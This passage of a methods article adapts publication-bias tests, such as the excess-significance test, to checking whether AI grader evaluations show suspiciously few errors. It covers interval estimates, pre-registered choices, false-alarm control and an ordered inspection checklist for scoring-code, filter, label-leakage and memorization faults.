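Another objection, from Morey (2015) in *The TES Challenge to Greg Francis*, is that Ioannidis and Trikalinos merely asserted that the expected count equals the sum of the probabilities. For a fixed set of studies, this is simple arithmetic and holds even if the studies are not independent. It can fail when the results determine how many studies there are. Suppose a laboratory runs studies with 50% power and stops after the first failure. If it ends up with five studies, exactly one has failed, although the formula gives an expected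 2.5 failures. The formula would fail in the same way if an evaluator kept adding items to a benchmark until the grader made an error.

Critics also objected to how Francis chose papers. Simonsohn (2012), in *It Does Not Follow*, called the analyses "ironically biased by cherry picking". Suppose 100 honest papers each report five studies with 60% power. In about eight of them, all five studies will be significant, because 0.6^5 is 7.8%. Anyone who tests only those eight will find an apparent excess of significant results in each, and readers who see only the eight critiques cannot tell that there were 92 other papers.

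Defenders of the test can answer some of these objections. Overestimated power raises the expected number of significant results, so it usually makes the test miss a real excess rather than report a false one. An excess that appears despite overestimated power is more convincing. Analysts can also repeat the test for a range of plausible effect sizes, as Ioannidis and Trikalinos recommended and Groß did with 431 statistical tests from security research. For graders, overestimated power corresponds to overconfidence, which hides faults, and underestimated power corresponds to underconfidence, which causes false alarms. Evaluators can measure a grader's accuracy on clean items, whereas meta-analysts seldom have a set of studies known to be free of bias.

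*Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (Schimmack, 2026), the most recent reassessment, compares six tests for missing studies under 5,184 simulated conditions. One is a newer version of the excess-significance test that allows effects to differ between studies. In the biased conditions, about 70% of the non-significant results were missing. False alarms were rare, but averaged over all conditions, no test detected the bias as much as 80% of the time.

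The two best methods were a step-function model, which estimates how often non-significant results go missing, and z-curve, which infers the number of missing results from the significant ones. The table shows how often they detected the bias when all non-significant results were equally likely to be missing.

| Studies | False positives among significant results | Step-function model | z-curve |
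|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 77% | 43% |
| 1,000 | None | 95% | 83% |
| 100 | 60% | 37% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 52% | 34% |

Schimmack concludes that analysts should estimate the amount of bias and give a confidence interval, because a test that finds no bias may have missed it. In the simulations, z-curve's intervals contained the true amount 97% of the time, compared with about half the time for the step-function model. Schimmack helped develop z-curve, so an independent comparison would be useful, but the case for reporting an interval does not depend on which method is better.

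The same advice applies to the error count. For the judge with nine errors in 200 answers, a 95% interval for the long-run number of errors is about 4 to 17, if errors are independent. Since 26 were expected, about 9 to 22 are missing, and a full explanation has to account for at least nine. Intervals are just as useful when a result doesn't raise an alarm. A judge with six errors in 100 verdicts at 90% confidence has a p-value of 0.12, but the interval is about 2 to 13 errors. The evaluation could be sound, or a fault could have removed up to eight of the ten expected errors.

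### Choosing the test in advance

In both disputes, people chose the data, the grouping or the target after seeing the results. Evaluators can avoid this by writing down their choices before they run the grader:

- the items, and the rule for dropping any of them
- the version of the answer key
- how they will read the confidence
- the confidence bands and the groups of related items
- the threshold, and whether they are looking for too few errors or also for too many

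If a suspicious score prompted the test, the evaluator's choice of test was not independent of the result. The best remedy is to apply the same test to new items. Evaluators should also report every test they ran, including those that found nothing suspicious. In *It really just does not follow, comments on Francis (2013)*, Simonsohn argues that developers of new tests should anticipate misuse and build in safeguards. For graders, one safeguard would be software that runs the same test on every evaluation and saves all the results, so nobody can report only the striking ones.

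Testing every evaluation creates false alarms. At a threshold of 0.01, a team that tests a new batch of verdicts every week has a 41% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing is wrong. Dividing the threshold by 52, as in the Bonferroni correction, reduces the chance to 1%.

Some teams instead keep adding verdicts to one set and check it after each addition. They can use a running product to limit false alarms across all these checks. Suppose the grader states 90% confidence and the team wants to detect a real agreement rate of 95%. The product starts at 1. Each match multiplies it by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056, and each error multiplies it by 0.05/0.10, or 0.5. If the grader is calibrated and its errors are independent, the product's expected value stays at 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 and triggers a false alarm is at most 1%, however often the team checks.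 This method needs more data than a single test of fixed size. An error-free run raises the alarm after 86 matches, compared with 44 in the fixed-size test.

Many alarms will be false if faults are rare, even with a well-controlled test. Suppose 2% of 10,000 evaluations have a fault, and the test detects half of these but raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. It will raise 100 correct alarms and 98 false ones. Underconfident graders would add false alarms. An alarm is therefore a good reason to inspect the evaluation, but not to accuse anyone or withdraw a score. Fisher wrote that most of Mendel's data "have been falsified", and biologists are still arguing about it.

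### The order of inspection

It makes sense to start with checks that need only the saved files, then rerun the grader, and leave work that needs new items or human labels until later. Before changing anything, the evaluator should save a copy of the prompts, replies, key, scripts and scores. The checks can then run in this order:

1. **Recount the errors.** Confirm the number of items and the source of the confidences, and recalculate the p-value with related items grouped together. This rules out a miscount and shows whether correlated errors could explain the result.
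2. **Test the scoring code.** Shuffle the saved labels, and separately replace the replies with blanks. If agreement falls as expected, the code is not comparing the key with itself or counting unreadable replies as matches.
3. **Trace the dropped items.** Compare the number of items before and after each filter, and rescore with the dropped items counted as errors, to see whether dropped disagreements could explain the whole shortage.
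4. **Trace the labels.** Find out who or what wrote each one, and whether they had seen the grader's verdicts. Independent labels rule out a key that copies the grader.
5. **Examine the grader's input.** Search the exact prompts for reference answers, then run pairs of identical items with opposite labels. Agreement of 50% on these pairs rules out labels that leak while the pipeline is running.
6. **Run the clean comparison set.** If the surplus disappears on equally difficult new items, general underconfidence is not the explanation. If it stays the same, underconfidence is probably sufficient to explain the alarm.
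7. **Look for memorized items.** Compare the grader's confidence on original and reworded questions, and check whether it matches labels known to be wrong. A negative result makes memorization less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The result of each check changes the probability of a fault. In the example with 100 error-free verdicts, suppose the 2% prior probability of a fault is split equally among four kinds: faulty scoring code, a faulty filter or key, labels in the prompt, and labels memorized in training. Suppose also, optimistically, that each check always detects its kind of fault.

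| Result so far | Probability of a fault |
|---|---|
| Perfect score, before inspection | 43% |
| Scoring code works | 36% |
| Filters and key are sound | 27% |
| No labels in the prompt | 16% |
| Surplus disappears on clean items | 65% |

The first three checks lower the probability of a fault because they rule out faults but not underconfidence. The result on the clean set then makes underconfidence much less likely, so memorized labels become the leading explanation. If the surplus had also appeared on the clean items, underconfidence would have become more likely instead.

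After repairing a fault, the evaluator should rescore the evaluation and recount the errors. If there are still too few errors, the remaining checks are necessary.
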